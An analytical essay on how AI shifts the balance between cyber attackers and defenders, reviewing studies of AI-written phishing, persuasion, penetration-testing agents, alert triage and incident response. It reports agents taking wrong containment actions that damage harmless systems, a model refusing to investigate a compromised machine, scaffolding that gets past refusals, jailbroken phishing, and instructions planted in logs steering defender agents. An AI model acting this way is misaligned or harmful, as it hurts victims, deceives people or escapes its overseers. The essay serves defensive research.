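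Attackers have exploited two (0.45%) of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The rate could be low because the other flaws were never useful to attackers, because maintainers fixed them before anyone exploited them, which is the aim of the project, or both.

### Does cheaper discovery favour attackers?

AI could make software flaws easier for everyone to find and exploit without speeding up repairs to match. Anthropic warns that models like its own Mythos make the existing delays between discovering a flaw and installing the fix more dangerous.

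Defenders can search for flaws before attackers do, especially if developers give them a capable model before releasing it to the public. They also hold the source code, so they can search more thoroughly than an outsider who has only the finished program. OpenAI argues in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that advanced models should help defenders find and deal with flaws before attackers find them.

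Searching for flaws before attackers do helps defenders when they can fix what they find quickly. Mozilla found 271 flaws and fixed them in a single version of its browser, so an attacker who later gets an equally good model will have 271 fewer flaws to find. These gains accumulate because a properly fixed flaw stays fixed. Anthropic expects developers to eventually catch most bugs before release.

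When repair is slow, though, the head start runs out before the flaw is fixed. Suppose defenders get a strong model 180 days before attackers do, and a flaw then waits 30 days for review, 60 for a patch and 120 for customers to install it (again, the numbers are invented). That takes 210 days in total, so attackers have 30 days to use the flaw. Finding the flaw a day earlier would shorten that period by only a day, while cutting the installation time to 90 days would eliminate it.

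Releasing a patch can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. AI may speed up that comparison. Customers who delay the update remain exposed, even if a defender found the flaw first.

Having the source code is also a smaller advantage for defenders than it sounds. Attackers can read open-source code too, and the published repair figures are worst for that code. The makers of closed software have source code that outsiders lack, but a good model can partly make up for not having it. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by reverse-engineering its components. The source code probably helps defenders more after discovery, when they have to find the cause of a flaw and change the code without breaking anything else.

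An unrepaired flaw does no harm if no attacker finds it, so the outcome also depends on how often separate searches find the same flaw. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck thinks that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic was holding them. Some of the duplicates may be findings that Anthropic entered twice. Garrity also identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, which is firmer evidence that others were finding the same flaws. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models are probably finding them too.

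Given the repair figures, the case for letting defenders search first holds only for software whose makers can keep up. A browser company with paid engineers and automatic updates can turn early discovery into protection within weeks. A volunteer with seven open reports can't, and neither can a hospital that has to schedule downtime before it updates a scanner. For them, another thousand confirmed flaws would mostly lengthen the queue, and an agent that wrote patches a reviewer could approve in ten minutes would help far more.

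## Social engineering and cognitive defence

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access or otherwise acting against their own interest. It may get an intruder into a network even when they can't find a flaw in its software. It belongs mainly to the delivery stage, because a deceptive message (phishing) can bring a malicious link or file to its victim. Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient.

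Cognitive defence takes four forms. A defender can detect deceptive messages, warn a person who is about to act on one, train people beforehand, or keep the deceiver busy with automated replies. Like the attack, all four seem to require a good idea of what another person knows, expects and will believe. The map therefore provisionally lists delivery as a skill shared by attackers and defenders.

### Experiments with AI-written phishing

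The early experiments were small. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites one published in 2024 with 112 participants. Up to 44% of recipients clicked when GPT-4 wrote the emails, compared with up to 79% when people wrote them using psychological techniques.

A second experiment from 2024 found no such gap. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. Among recipients of an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person checked the system's work.

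Each group had only about 25 people, so when 54% of a group clicked, the true click rate could be from about 35% to 72%. A formatting fault also changed the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13 recipients. The experiment is good evidence that AI-written spear phishing works much better than ordinary phishing, but it is too small to rank AI against experts.

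Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger trial at a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Their system searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write them a message. The university had told its staff to expect a test in the coming weeks.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
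| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, because it divides by the emails sent instead of those delivered.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but part of that difference probably comes from who received which email. Everyone who got a personalised email had some information about them on the public web, while most people who got a generic one apparently had none. Among people with a small or medium amount of public information, about 12% clicked on the personalised emails and about 7% on the AI's generic one, so personalisation raised the rate about 1.7 times. Among people with the most public information, it made little difference (6.3% against 5.6%).

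The human researcher did more than twice as well as the AI. Even allowing for the small number of emails, the researcher's true rate was probably at least 17%. But the AI in this trial was a set of small open models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, running on a single graphics card. Current models would presumably do better, so the 24.2% is probably not an upper limit for them.

Cost matters more than the click rate for many attackers. The researcher spent seven minutes on each target, while the AI cost about three cents per target. At the rates in the table, a thousand targets would yield about 104 clicks for $30 with the AI, and about 242 clicks for 117 hours of skilled work with the researcher. A spy who has to reach one particular official might still prefer the researcher, but a criminal who will accept any victim would prefer the AI.

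*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines why personal details make social engineering more effective. In the study, 180 American workers each saw eight messages that GPT-4o wrote with four different amounts of information about their jobs. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the model had the least information and 43.0% when it had the most. The share of all responses in which they would report the message to their employer fell from about 25% to 16%.

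The percentages come from a survey in which everybody knew the messages were fake, so they don't predict clicks in a real inbox. The participants' explanations are more useful. Details that fitted their work made a message believable, while wrong or vague details made it suspicious. Of the 62 comments about the use of email rather than, say, a call or a chat message, 58 gave it as a reason for suspicion. The participants had supplied the facts about their jobs themselves, whereas an attacker has to find them and will get some wrong.

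An intruder who is already inside an organisation can use internal information to make phishing more effective. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarises an 11-month trial of AI-written phishing on about 9,000 staff. Emails that drew on internal information had an "entry rate" (presumably the share of people who entered their details) of 9.76%, against 0.21% for emails that used only outside information. That gap is many times larger than any between AI and human writers, which suggests that the map should list phishing from a stolen account separately.

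### What tests of fraud and persuasion add

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at UK AISI worked with law enforcement experts to test whether models would assist with romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. Each test was a series of requests, because criminals rarely get everything they need from one question. Graders scored whether an answer was ready to use and whether it gave the criminal more than a basic web search would.

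AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models, in which 88.5% of the answers scored low on readiness for use. Only 5% to 7% looked usable or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of those came from openly available models with weakened or missing safeguards. Larger and newer models were no more helpful to criminals, so AISI concludes that the risk depends on safeguards rather than capability.

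That conclusion goes a little too far. Refusals score low, so a model that refuses everything gets a low score however capable it is. A test of whether capability matters would have to compare strong and weak models that all comply. Safeguards also fail more often than the result suggests. Heiding and colleagues got past them easily, and the models they used never refused to research a target. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), a trial with 108 older volunteers in California, Meta AI wrote one of the emails without objection even though the researchers had stated the malicious purpose.

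The framework and the phishing trials also measure different kinds of help. A competent fraudster doesn't need advice on fraud but may well want thousands of emails written quickly, and a test that compares a model's advice with a web search will miss most of that benefit. On the other hand, the framework covers frauds that often involve no break-in, such as persuading an accountant to pay a false invoice. Its scores, high or low, are therefore weak evidence of how much a model helps with intrusions.

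Experiments on political persuasion are much larger but less directly about social engineering. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes a study, published in *Science* in December 2025, in which 19 models tried to change the minds of more than 76,000 participants on 707 political issues. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and the more persuasive models made more false claims. Personalisation added less than one percentage point.

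That last result need not contradict the phishing trials, because personal details serve a different purpose in each. Someone reading a political argument knows it is an argument and weighs the reasons, whereas in a phishing email the details serve as evidence that the sender is genuine. A model that is poor at changing opinions could therefore still write a believable note about a meeting.

Changes in opinion may not predict changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of several minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points over a control group that had discussed a neutral topic. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. With only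 15 versions to compare in one experiment and 8 in the other, the study could have missed a moderate link, but fact-heavy arguments did best on opinions and worst on signatures.

To sign the petition, participants had to go to another website and enter a name and email address, which superficially resembles what a phishing email asks for. But the petition was real, the participants were being paid for their attention, and most of the effect came from people who already sympathised. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside a survey is getting anyone to have the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat elite debaters at changing attitudes and a professional canvassing firm at raising charitable donations, again with people who had agreed to take part. These experiments are evidence that models can persuade people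 who are already listening, but they don't show that a model can get a stranger to listen or to believe a false identity.

### Long conversations and false faces

Romance scammers spend weeks building a victim's trust before exploiting it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged text messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and four (18%) agreed when the human asked.

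This is closer to an intrusion than anything in the political experiments, because many intruders need to persuade somebody to install a program. But the sample was tiny, and ten of the 32 people who began the study dropped out. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and they recommended a different kind of app. An experienced scammer might have done better than 18%.

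The same researchers interviewed people who had worked inside scam operations. All 34 asked about AI reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. Scammers routinely made short video calls with a swapped face to "prove" their identity. No interviewee described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and that syndicates kept the final step, in which the victim hands over the money, for their most skilled staff.

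The interviews show that criminals use false faces and voices. They can't show how many victims would have seen through the scam without them, and both of AISI's studies were limited to text. (UK AISI announced a partnership on voice security with the speech company ElevenLabs in February 2026.) Even without a success rate, defenders can conclude that a short video call no longer proves who somebody is. Asking whether they are a machine doesn't prove it either, because the AI in the trust experiment was instructed to deny it, and the instructions overrode the models' safeguards.

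### Detectors and honest mail

Ordinary filters seem poorly equipped to stop such messages before anyone has to judge them. Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through their university's commercial filter, which flagged one. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which several widely used filters, including Gmail's, became much less accurate after a language model rephrased known phishing emails.

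Some language models can do far better. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 381 emails, counting an email as flagged if the model rated it more than 50% likely to be suspicious. Claude flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from the click experiment and 11% of the legitimate emails.

Claude caught every AI-written email and every one written by human experts. All ten of its misses were among the 53 everyday phishing emails that the team had collected from public databases, which one would expect to be the easy ones. The AI-written emails all came from one tool with one template, so Claude may have picked up on something they shared. It often mentioned the sender's address, which the researchers had to invent. Czybik and colleagues similarly note that a filter could have reliably caught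 their own emails by the senders' names, once somebody knew which names to look for. But an attacker can change both the name and the address.

The bigger problem is that the test set had only 18 legitimate emails, all from the researchers' own inboxes. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The absence of false alarms in this test therefore doesn't rule out a false alarm rate too high for any office to tolerate.

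Even a low false-positive rate can be too high, because nearly all email is legitimate. In a hypothetical example, suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a week, of which 100 are phishing, and its detector catches 97% of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Each week it would flag 97 phishing emails and 999 legitimate ones.

| | Phishing | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
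| Received | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 97 | 999 | 1,096 |
| Let through | 3 | 98,901 | 98,904 |

Of the 1,096 flagged emails, fewer than 9% are phishing. If *p* is the share of all mail that is phishing, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged mail that is phishing is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For half of the flagged emails to be phishing, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show that a detector's rate is that low, a tester would need to run it on roughly 3,000 legitimate emails without a single false alarm.

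The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged message. Holding back 999 legitimate emails a week would soon lose the company an order or a job applicant. Adding a warning to them does less harm, but people who see ten warnings on legitimate mail for every one on phishing will learn to ignore them. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) found that models also raise false alarms on websites, often flagging genuine sites because they ask visitors for information, as any bank's login page does.

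### Training, warnings and wasted time

Training is meant to improve recipients' judgement rather than the email filter. Czybik and colleagues call the evidence mixed, citing three studies in which it worked and three in which it had little effect. At their own university, two training campaigns in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and a very similar generic email in the new trial had a lower rate of 4.1%. Staff may have learned to recognise that sort of message, or more of them may have been on holiday. Any protection from the training was much weaker against the personalised emails.

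In the 11-month trial, people who had fallen for an earlier campaign were two to three times as likely as others to fall for the AI-written emails, even after training. They might have done worse without the training, so this doesn't prove that it failed. But the result suggests that organisations should identify repeat victims and give them stronger technical protection before more training.

Czybik and colleagues cite a controlled field trial in which people who had received a warning clicked on fewer phishing emails than people who had not. In their own study, all recipients had received a warning and links to training material, but about one in ten of those sent a personalised email still clicked.

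After a general warning, people have to be suspicious of everything for a few weeks, which few can keep up. An AI system could in principle alert them at the right moment, for example when a message supposedly from a colleague arrives from an unfamiliar address. Francia and colleagues' results suggest that this could help, since people already notice when a request or a channel doesn't fit. However, the alerts would depend on a detector and would include all of its false alarms.

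Automated replies that keep scammers busy require no judgement from the victim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes scam operations in which about 87% of the workers spend their time on the early conversations. The tactic therefore looks promising, because talking to a machine would leave these workers less time for victims. But scammers drop unpromising targets early, so the machine has to seem trusting, available and rich. The tactic will also become much less effective once scammers automate the early conversations, since it would then waste only computing time. Many of the workers are also victims of trafficking, who may suffer if their results are poor.

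The minutes of scammers' time that such a project wastes are easy to count but are a poor measure of what it achieves. To support an entry in the map, a field trial would have to show that the scammers reached fewer people, or that the conversations gave banks and police information they used, such as the accounts victims were told to pay into.

### Does skill at persuading carry over to detecting?

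If attack and defence both draw on the same ability to model other people, the models that deceive best should also be good at spotting deception. Nobody seems to have tested this properly on phishing, though Heiding and colleagues come closest. In their study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote emails that fooled more than half of their recipients, and it also recognised all of those emails as suspicious. GPT-4o's skill at writing believable messages did not carry over to detection. It wrote the messages that participants in Francia and colleagues' study found fairly convincing, but in Heiding and colleagues' test it caught only 14% of the phishing emails it had written itself.

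Games of hidden identity, in which some players lie and the others try to identify them, allow a more direct comparison. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several such studies. In one, models lied readily but were easy to deceive. In another, some models were better at persuasion and others at deduction. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o and asked a related model, GPT-4-Turbo, to pick out the liars from the transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate than it was on transcripts of human games. Kao interprets this as a sign that the AI players deceive better than humans, but another possible explanation is that copies of one model sound alike whether or not they are lying.

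Deception is hard to detect partly because deceptive messages can look honest. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested detectors on arguments by people who didn't believe what they were arguing, some of which were factually correct. Systems that had done well on other datasets performed close to chance. Language models tended to label everything truthful, but leaned towards labelling it deceptive when prompted to reason step by step. They were judging whether the statements were true rather than whether the writer was sincere. In the romance experiment, too, most individual messages would have been friendly, and *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) notes that popular safety filters flagged none of those conversations.

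All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may have improved at both tasks. That would not settle the question either, since general improvement could explain both gains. A proper test would take many models of similar general ability, measure how often each one's messages deceive people and how often each one recognises deception, and see whether the two rankings agree.

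A fair test of phishing detectors would also have to include honest mail written by AI. Most tests compare AI-written phishing with honest mail written by people, so a detector can do well just by recognising AI's polished style. Some people in Francia and colleagues' survey used similar clues, distrusting stock phrases and a mechanical tone. As more staff use AI to draft ordinary emails, these clues will appear in honest and dishonest mail alike, and a detector that relied on them would either flag many honest emails or have to ignore the clues. A fair test would therefore include honest and deceptive messages by both people and AI, and report false alarms separately for the two honest groups. Detectors that judge only the wording could lose nearly all their ability to identify phishing in such a test, while those that check facts outside the text, such as whether the colleague really sent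 the message, should lose little.

On this evidence, the label "shared skill" does not fit the whole delivery row. The four forms of cognitive defence relate to the attack in different ways, so the map should list them separately.

| Form of defence | What the defender's model has to do | Relation to the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Establish whether a message is what it claims to be | Opposed tasks |
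| Warning | Get a busy person to stop and check | Shared skill |
| Training | Write realistic practice messages | Same task, but only as a rehearsal |
| Occupying the deceiver | Keep up a false identity in conversation | Same task, until one side asks for money or access |

Training falls under the same rule as penetration testing, since Czybik and colleagues' emails differed from a real attack only in what happened after the click. Keeping the deceiver occupied is the most dual-use of the four. An agent that can pass for a lonely investor for a week could also pass for the scammer, so a developer who blocks one use will have trouble allowing the other.

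### Defences that don't rely on judgement

Better judgement among employees gives limited protection, because an intruder needs only one mistake. If each of 50 employees independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. Training that halved each employee's risk would reduce that to 92%. Czybik and colleagues therefore regard technical controls as the most reliable and scalable protection, and want organisations to assume that somebody will click.

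Some login methods make a click on a phishing link much less useful to the attacker. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the user's device holds a secret that it will use only with the genuine site's address. A fake page has a different address, so the device gives it nothing that works on the real site, even if the user is fooled. One-time codes sent by text message are weaker, because a person can type the code into the wrong page. Better AI-written phishing therefore makes a good deal of difference to the security of text-message codes, but none to that of passkeys or hardware keys.

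This protects only the login. It won't stop somebody from opening a malicious file or paying a false invoice, and a caller may persuade the help desk to register a new device. Other controls cover some of these cases without relying on employees to judge whether a message is genuine. An organisation can open risky files in an isolated environment, limit what any one account can reach, and require a second person to approve a payment after calling the supplier on a number already on record.

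Verification checks slow payments and lock some staff out, and somebody will ask for an exception. An attacker with a good model will probably target the people who can grant one. The help desk should therefore follow a fixed procedure for resetting a login and not be allowed to skip it, even for a caller who sounds like the chief executive.

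## Intrusion inside a network, and its detection and repair

Exploitation, installation and actions on objectives take place on the victim's systems. Defenders can try the break-in themselves beforehand, work out what a suspicious program does, and look for signs of an intruder. Once they find an intruder, they can contain the damage, for instance by disconnecting a machine, and then restore service.

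### Breaking in with permission

A penetration tester does the same work as an intruder, but has the owner's permission and writes a report at the end. A model needs the same abilities to get into a server in either case, and nothing on the server shows whether the person directing the model has permission.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and human professionals on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend up to ten hours looking for weaknesses. They also ran several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to sub-agents that work in parallel, and a separate module checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other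 used a mixture of models. Each finding earned points for severity and technical difficulty.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | About $60 (typical rate) |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| CyAgent (a simpler agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | Not given |

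The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third by number of valid findings, because one professional who ranked below it had 13, though most of those were easier.

The version that came second cost about as much as a professional. The $18 an hour given alongside this result in the study's summary was the cost of another version, which came seventh and got nearly half of its findings wrong. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched each run throughout, or of the time people spent rejecting false findings.

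Some of the false findings came from misreading web pages. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords had worked when the site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person would have seen at once. It also missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it required a graphical interface. However, both versions got into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers failed to load it. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

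The study also shows that capture-the-flag challenges can miss differences between agents that appear on a live network. On Cybench's challenges, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. Scaffolding also affected refusals. The agents Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, but the same underlying models did not refuse it when run in ARTEMIS.

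These results are evidence about breaking in, so they belong in both columns of the map's exploitation row. They don't show how well an intruder could stay hidden, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS also tended to report a weakness and move on, whereas the best professionals were more likely to use it to get further into the network, as an intruder would. All the models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

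### Writing and analysing malware

Writing malware and analysing it both require knowing how an operating system starts programs, how encryption works and what security software looks for. But the writer builds a program for a known purpose and can run it to see whether it works. The analyst has to work out what the program does and why, often without its source code, including anything it does only in certain conditions.

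Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who sold ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't have made essential parts, such as the encryption, work without Claude. This is one case, but Anthropic's later study of banned accounts found hundreds of people using Claude for malware.

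An analyst who didn't understand encryption could presumably get the same help from the same model, but there is less evidence on the defensive side. CyberSOCEval's low scores for malware analysis are from 2025. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's own investigation agent on 794 simulated incidents in cloud systems. When an alert concerned a malicious file, the agent recognised 96.3% of the real attacks but dismissed only 47.8% of the false alarms. Begimher and colleagues attribute the weak result to sparse records of activity on individual machines, so better logs might help the agent more than a better understanding of malware would.

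In the map's installation row, the defender's job is to find whatever lets the intruder back in. *SecRespond* tested 23 models on disk copies from ten cloud machines that its researchers had broken into. Most of the intruder's actions had set off no alert. The models averaged 75.4% on finding malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% on finding the intruder's ways of keeping access. A conventional scanner scored 43.6% and 2.1% respectively. The agents missed a lot, but they were far better than the scanner at finding the intruder's ways back in.

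Nobody seems to have tested the same models on both writing and analysing malware, so the label "shared skill" is based on the knowledge that both jobs require, not on evidence that models improve at them together.

### Hiding and detecting

Much of intrusion detection is triage, in which analysts in security operations centres either close an alert or pass it on for deeper investigation. If they close an alert caused by a real intrusion, it may get no further review.

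*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts recorded during a four-day attack, 225 of which came from the attack itself. The agents had to search the surrounding logs for evidence. With GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model, five common agent designs missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts.

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. When none of their searches returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. These agents failed to judge when they had searched thoroughly enough. Knowing how to hide an attack wouldn't necessarily have helped them, which is a good reason to class concealment and detection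 as opposed tasks.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents gather evidence, challenge the proposed verdict and make the final decision. The system applies a stricter standard to closing an alert than to passing it on. On the same alerts, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on about a dozen harmless ones.

This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Forwarding only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than the new system did. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it means the results may not hold for more varied attacks. Nearly all of the attack alerts recorded scanning of a website, and only two concerned an intruder gaining extra rights on a machine.

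Agents scored higher in other tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports 97% to 98% accuracy for GPT-5 and 89% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prepared alerts from two datasets. One dataset had only five real attacks, and both models missed one of them. Amazon's agent caught 97.1% of the attacks in SIR-Bench and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although the rejection rate calculated from the study's figures for the four incident types is about 69%. For comparison, Begimher and colleagues estimate that human analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those estimates come from general operational data, so they don't show how analysts would have done on the same cases.

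These results suggest that agents can triage many alerts well when the evidence is easy to find, but their miss rate depends heavily on how they search and on who designed the test.

### What happens in working security teams

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, found that only 9 of 87 core studies used real alerts from a security operations centre or tested a system in operation. The rest used public benchmarks, simulations or very limited data. A prototype by Lazer and colleagues is an extreme case, with perfect scores on a test of six invented alerts.

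*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent that gathered evidence for an alert and drafted a report. The agent could read the centre's systems but not change them. In the study's last four months, six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts.

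The analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%. They often had context that the agent lacked. For example, the agent marked 15 alerts about one kind of network connection as uncertain, and the analysts closed them as harmless because students at the university routinely set up such connections. In seven cases the agent called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues count only one of these as a clear error by the agent.

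The agent's heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, but this estimate relies on analysts' recollection of how long the work used to take. The study also can't show how many attacks the agent missed, because nobody independently checked the alerts that both the agent and the analysts had dismissed.

Its most useful finding may be that few analysts used the agent until it began attaching screenshots from the systems it had consulted. They would not rely on its text, even when it was correct, because a model could have made it up. Even an accurate agent may therefore save a security team no time if its answers are hard to check.

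Controlled experiments have produced larger gains. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft in which analysts with the company's agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They spent more time on malicious emails and didn't simply approve the agent's verdicts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts with an AI tool finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the alliance produced its study with the tool's vendor, so I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

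### Harm from automatic containment

A person made the final decision in all of these teams. An agent that can disconnect machines by itself might stop an intruder sooner, but it can also cut off access to a hospital's patient records because of a false alarm.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this trade-off in a simulation. An attacker advances from a phishing email to stealing data over 15 steps, while the defending agent reads logs and emails and can isolate machines, block web domains or reset accounts. Four models each played 40 episodes. The last column below shows the share of episodes with a wrong action, counting only episodes in which the model acted.

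| Model | Took any containment action | Took a wrong one | Average step of first action | Wrong, if it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 72% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they usually acted against something harmless as well. Barnes describes this as a lack of restraint and credits Sonnet 4.5 with partial calibration. The last column suggests that this credit is too generous. Sonnet 4.5 made fewer mistakes mainly because it did nothing in more than a third of the episodes, and the scoring did not penalize letting the attacker continue. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek 3.2 to do some unnecessary damage.

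Attackers can also exploit an agent's readiness to act. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and logs that the agents had to read. Crude instructions rarely worked, but those that fitted the context influenced the agents' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. An intruder could in principle use a defender's agent to disconnect the defender's own machines.

These early 2026 results come from simulated logs and measure time in steps, which are a poor substitute for minutes. They are still a good reason for the map to record time to containment and wrong containment together, because GPT-5.2 would look like the best defender if judged on speed alone.

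### Sorting stolen data

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. Claude helped with the break-ins and with the last stage of the attack, in which it chose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The Hacker News (2025) adds that Claude extracted thousands of individual records, including medical ones, from the stolen files, and that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

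The case is strong evidence that an agent can do this work, because Anthropic could see it happening on its own service. It doesn't show that any victims paid, or that the analysis made them pay more.

Similar reports have followed. Samusenko's *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists", 2026) reports that a gang called TITAN claims its own AI system sorts up to 700 gigabytes of stolen documents in under an hour, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the most a victim can afford. The security company Positive Technologies relayed the claim, but the gang has good reason to exaggerate what it can find. Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) describes a November case in which Russian hackers stole hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company and used AI to set the ransom and negotiate. If extortionists run their own models, AI companies can't cut off their access by banning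 accounts.

The victim has to sort the same files. A hospital, for example, needs to know whose records the intruder took, so that it can warn those patients, and which documents could do the most harm if published. Sorting stolen data is therefore the same task for both sides until the intruder uses the results to demand a ransom. It should have its own entry in the map, separate from theft and recovery, which are opposed tasks. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test of how well agents do this work for victims.

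### Repairing what the intruder left

*SecRespond* tested models on both detection and repair planning, and every model scored lower on planning. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best scores, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines.

The plans failed mostly because they stopped too early. A model would remove a malicious program but leave stolen passwords unchanged, or fail to check that the machine's normal services still worked. Incomplete repair can be almost as bad as none, because an intruder needs only one way back in. If an intruder has left four ways in and an agent has an independent 80% chance of removing each, it has only a 41% chance of removing all four.

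*SecRespond* graded the plans without carrying them out, so it can't show how often a repair would have broken something. Three of the language models tested were also the judges. Opus 4.7, the best model in the test, has an average that leaves out one of the ten machines, because its safeguards made it refuse every attempt to investigate that machine. A defender with a compromised machine could have been refused help in the same way.

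*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports that a small agent built for incident response had a recovery time 23% shorter than that of leading general models. The test was a simulation run by a language model, and the researchers say they still need more realistic estimates of how long each action takes. The result compares response plans and is of little use for predicting how soon a real hospital could reopen its booking system.

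### Anticipating, responding and learning

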